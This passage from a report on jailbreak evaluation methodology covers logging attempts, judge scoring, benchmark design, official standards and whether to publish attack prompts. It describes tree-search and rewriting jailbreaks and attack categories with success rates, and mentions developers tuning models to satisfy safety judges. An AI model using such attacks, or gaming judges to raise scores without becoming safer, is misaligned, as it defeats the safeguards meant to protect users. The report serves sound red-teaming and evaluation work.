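Franco's main results list 393 successes against Fable 5 and 685 against Fable 5.1. Franco also counts successes by the step at which they occurred, to show how quickly tree search works, and those counts total 477 and 670. Franco doesn't explain the difference, and a reader can't work out which successes the step counts include. Someone with a record of every attempt could probably find out in a few minutes.

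### Why to keep a log of every attempt

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail. They ran new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not enough.

A good log has one entry for each response. It includes the request's identifier, the full prompt and response, the attack's settings, the time, any error message, and every judge's score. With that information, researchers can repair some faults but not others:

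| Fault that someone finds later | Can a full log fix it? |
|---|---|
| One study allowed more attempts | usually, by counting only its first few |
| The studies used different judges | mostly, by rescoring the saved responses |
| The studies had different shares of each category | yes, by reweighting |
| Nobody tested whether the difference was chance | yes, and with a paired test if the requests match |
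| The evaluators counted failed calls as refusals | yes, by separating the two |
| One attacker model was weaker | no, someone has to run the attack again |
| Nobody measured the baseline | no, someone has to send the plain requests |

A published success rate, on its own, is not enough to fix any of these.

A long test can be shortened to match a short one only if the log keeps the attempts in their original order. For an adaptive attack, the log must also show which search each prompt belongs to. Franco's repeated-rewriting attack ran up to eight searches in parallel for up to 12 rounds each, or as many as 96 prompts per request. The first 12 prompts of one search are a very different attack from the first 12 across all eight, because the first set includes 12 rounds of learning from replies and the second only one or two.

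Evaluators should log whole responses. Franco read a sample of the persuasion jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 that all five judges had confirmed, and about a fifth of the responses opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing. Most of these went on to supply the harmful content. A reviewer who saw only the opening lines would have mistaken correct verdicts for judge errors.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example of these problems from their own study, which draws on a student thesis that does not fully specify which responses each judge received. The thesis also gives the StrongREJECT formula without rescaling the 1-to-5 ratings, so every answer that wasn't a refusal would score at least 1 and pass the 0.5 threshold. The average scores they report are all between 0 and 1, so the code probably rescaled the ratings, but Nguyen and colleagues say this still needs to be checked. The judge's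 original ratings for each response would show whether it did.

### What three sets of recommendations add

Chouldechova and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Maple and colleagues agree that evaluators should define success, measure what happens without an attack, and check the judge against human labels. Their other advice differs mainly because they are trying to solve different problems.

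Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators first ask whether the quantities they plan to compare would support their claim, then check the requests and measure the judge's errors for each system and attack.

Nguyen and colleagues give the most detailed list, including random seeds, numerical precision and the tokenizer, because they want another researcher to be able to repeat the test. They ask for separate counts of calls to the tested system, the attacker model and the judge. They also want evaluators to repeat the whole test, since 100 responses within one run don't show how much a second run would differ.

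They recommend that the final judge should have no part in the attack, because a search can raise a scorer's ratings without getting any useful help from the tested system. They broke this rule in their own study, where Qwen3-30B wrote prompts for one attack, guided another, and was also one of the final judges. They disclose this, so readers can treat the results for those two attacks with more caution.

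The MLCommons team is building a benchmark to run repeatedly, so it adds rules for choosing what to test. It selects systems by download counts on a recorded date, which leaves less room to pick systems that make a result look good. It also judges the baseline by a safety standard written for a separate benchmark. Maple and colleagues argue that when researchers write their own definition of harm for a jailbreak study, nobody can compare the baseline with the same system's results on an ordinary safety test.

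For the baseline, Nguyen and colleagues want the plain request to get as many tries as the attack, while MLCommons sends each plain request to each system once. Both approaches are reasonable, because extra tries raise a best-of-K rate but do not, on average, raise the share of unsafe responses that MLCommons reports.

Nguyen and colleagues also advise against combining harm, cost and success into one score, whereas MLCommons gives each system a grade. A grade helps someone choose between eight systems, but it can't replace the separate figures. For example, two systems with the same grade under attack may have very different baselines.

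A team planning a test could use the list by Nguyen and colleagues almost unchanged. But the team should first work through the questions from Chouldechova and colleagues, because careful records won't fix an invalid comparison.

### Official guidance

Little official guidance deals directly with jailbreak success rates, and most of what exists is voluntary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, AI 800-2, and took comments on it until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the guide as a step towards voluntary practices that make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST's *New Report* introduces a companion publication, AI 800-3, on statistical models for benchmark results, which could help evaluators fill in the record's uncertainty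 entry. In August, NIST (2026) released another draft, AI 200-2, and invited comments from evaluators and from people who use evaluation reports, including procurement specialists.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document for evaluations in July. It explicitly excludes red-team testing, automated or not, and the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still publish a misleading ASR. The UK AI Security Institute, a member of the network, has separate principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. These cover red-teaming but, like the network's document, are voluntary.

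The closest match to the record may be ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists as under development. It will cover red-teaming, the interpretation of results, and documentation for AI systems that take and produce text. Singapore proposed it, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*, and MLCommons has contributed advice on what evaluators should disclose. A related document, ISO/IEC 42119-7, will give guidance on planning and carrying out red-teaming for AI systems of any kind. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS), puts it at an early stage as of April 2025. Companies have to follow ISO standards only if a law or contract requires it.

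Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct adversarial testing and document it. These companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Act doesn't set a formula for the jailbreak success rate or require the companies to publish their logs, so a buyer who wants the full record will probably have to ask for it in the contract.

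### Open or controlled release

Evaluators disagree about how much of this evidence the public should see. Chao and colleagues archive the prompts from attacks submitted to JailbreakBench so that other researchers can reproduce the results and compare new attacks with old ones. They also hope this will speed up work on defences, since a small laboratory can test one against existing prompts without building its own attacks.

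Open release also lets outsiders find mistakes. One study's researchers published all 160 of their "harmful" requests, which allowed Chouldechova and colleagues to show that many were harmless.

MLCommons publishes its methods and overall results but withholds the attack prompts, the names of the attacks, the code, and the models that make up its judge. Maple and colleagues warn that published prompts could help people misuse models, including open-weight models, which nobody can recall to fix. They add that developers could train on the prompts or tune their models to satisfy the judge, which would improve their scores without making the models safer. They also cite research that rated most public benchmarks as having almost no longevity. Because publication is irreversible, they base each decision on the worst harm that could realistically follow.

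Keeping attacks secret makes errors harder for outsiders to find. MLCommons disclosed that one of its attacks had used a model that was also under test, but readers could not have discovered this without knowing which attacks the benchmark included. Secrecy can also make results harder to interpret. Attacks based on role-play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while the averages for encoding tricks and several other categories were between 12.0% and 14.9%. Without seeing the attacks, it is hard to tell whether encoding is a weak technique or MLCommons picked weak examples of it.

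MLCommons keeps the full evidence for authorised auditors and researchers. Reviews so far include a member organisation's review of the attack code. This is better than no review, but an outside critic's review would be more convincing because a consortium member is not fully independent.

MLCommons also withholds each system's results for individual hazards, partly because they are too imprecise. Child-safety experts advised that such results would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. But MLCommons has agreed to publish them only with margins of error, and it can't yet calculate margins that include the judge's mistakes. If a system responded unsafely to two of the 24 plain requests for a hazard, sampling error alone would give its rate a 95% interval of about 2% to 26%. Withholding these results for now seems right, because publishing them could steer people away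 from a system that was no worse than the others.

Open release suits research that compares attacks on older models, where the prompts add little danger and other researchers need to check the work. A benchmark that companies will use to choose products year after year is better suited to controlled release, provided independent reviewers can see the evidence.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private but publishes results for each model, the data behind its charts, measurement dates and a log of changes. It also labels its jailbreak figures as rates per attempt, so readers know the denominator. Stanford AIMS Lab has a table of results for six models on 48 items from h4rm3l, the collection of static attacks that Franco used. The table identifies each item by a code instead of its question text. Researchers can still see which items each model failed on, which is enough for a paired test.

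Governments can also hold the test data themselves. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. It will start with models that process images as well as text. It isn't a red-teaming programme, but a similar arrangement could work for jailbreaks.

Under either approach, evaluators can publish almost the whole record, including the snapshot, dates, settings, selection rule, category counts, baseline rates, attempt budget, success criteria, judge error rates and denominators. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor who later receives the prompts can then confirm that they haven't changed since the evaluators published the hash.

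Results for each request are harder to release safely when they concern weapons, because an attacker could use them to find the model most likely to help. For that hazard, MLCommons expects to publish only averages across all systems, so only authorised reviewers would see the detailed results.
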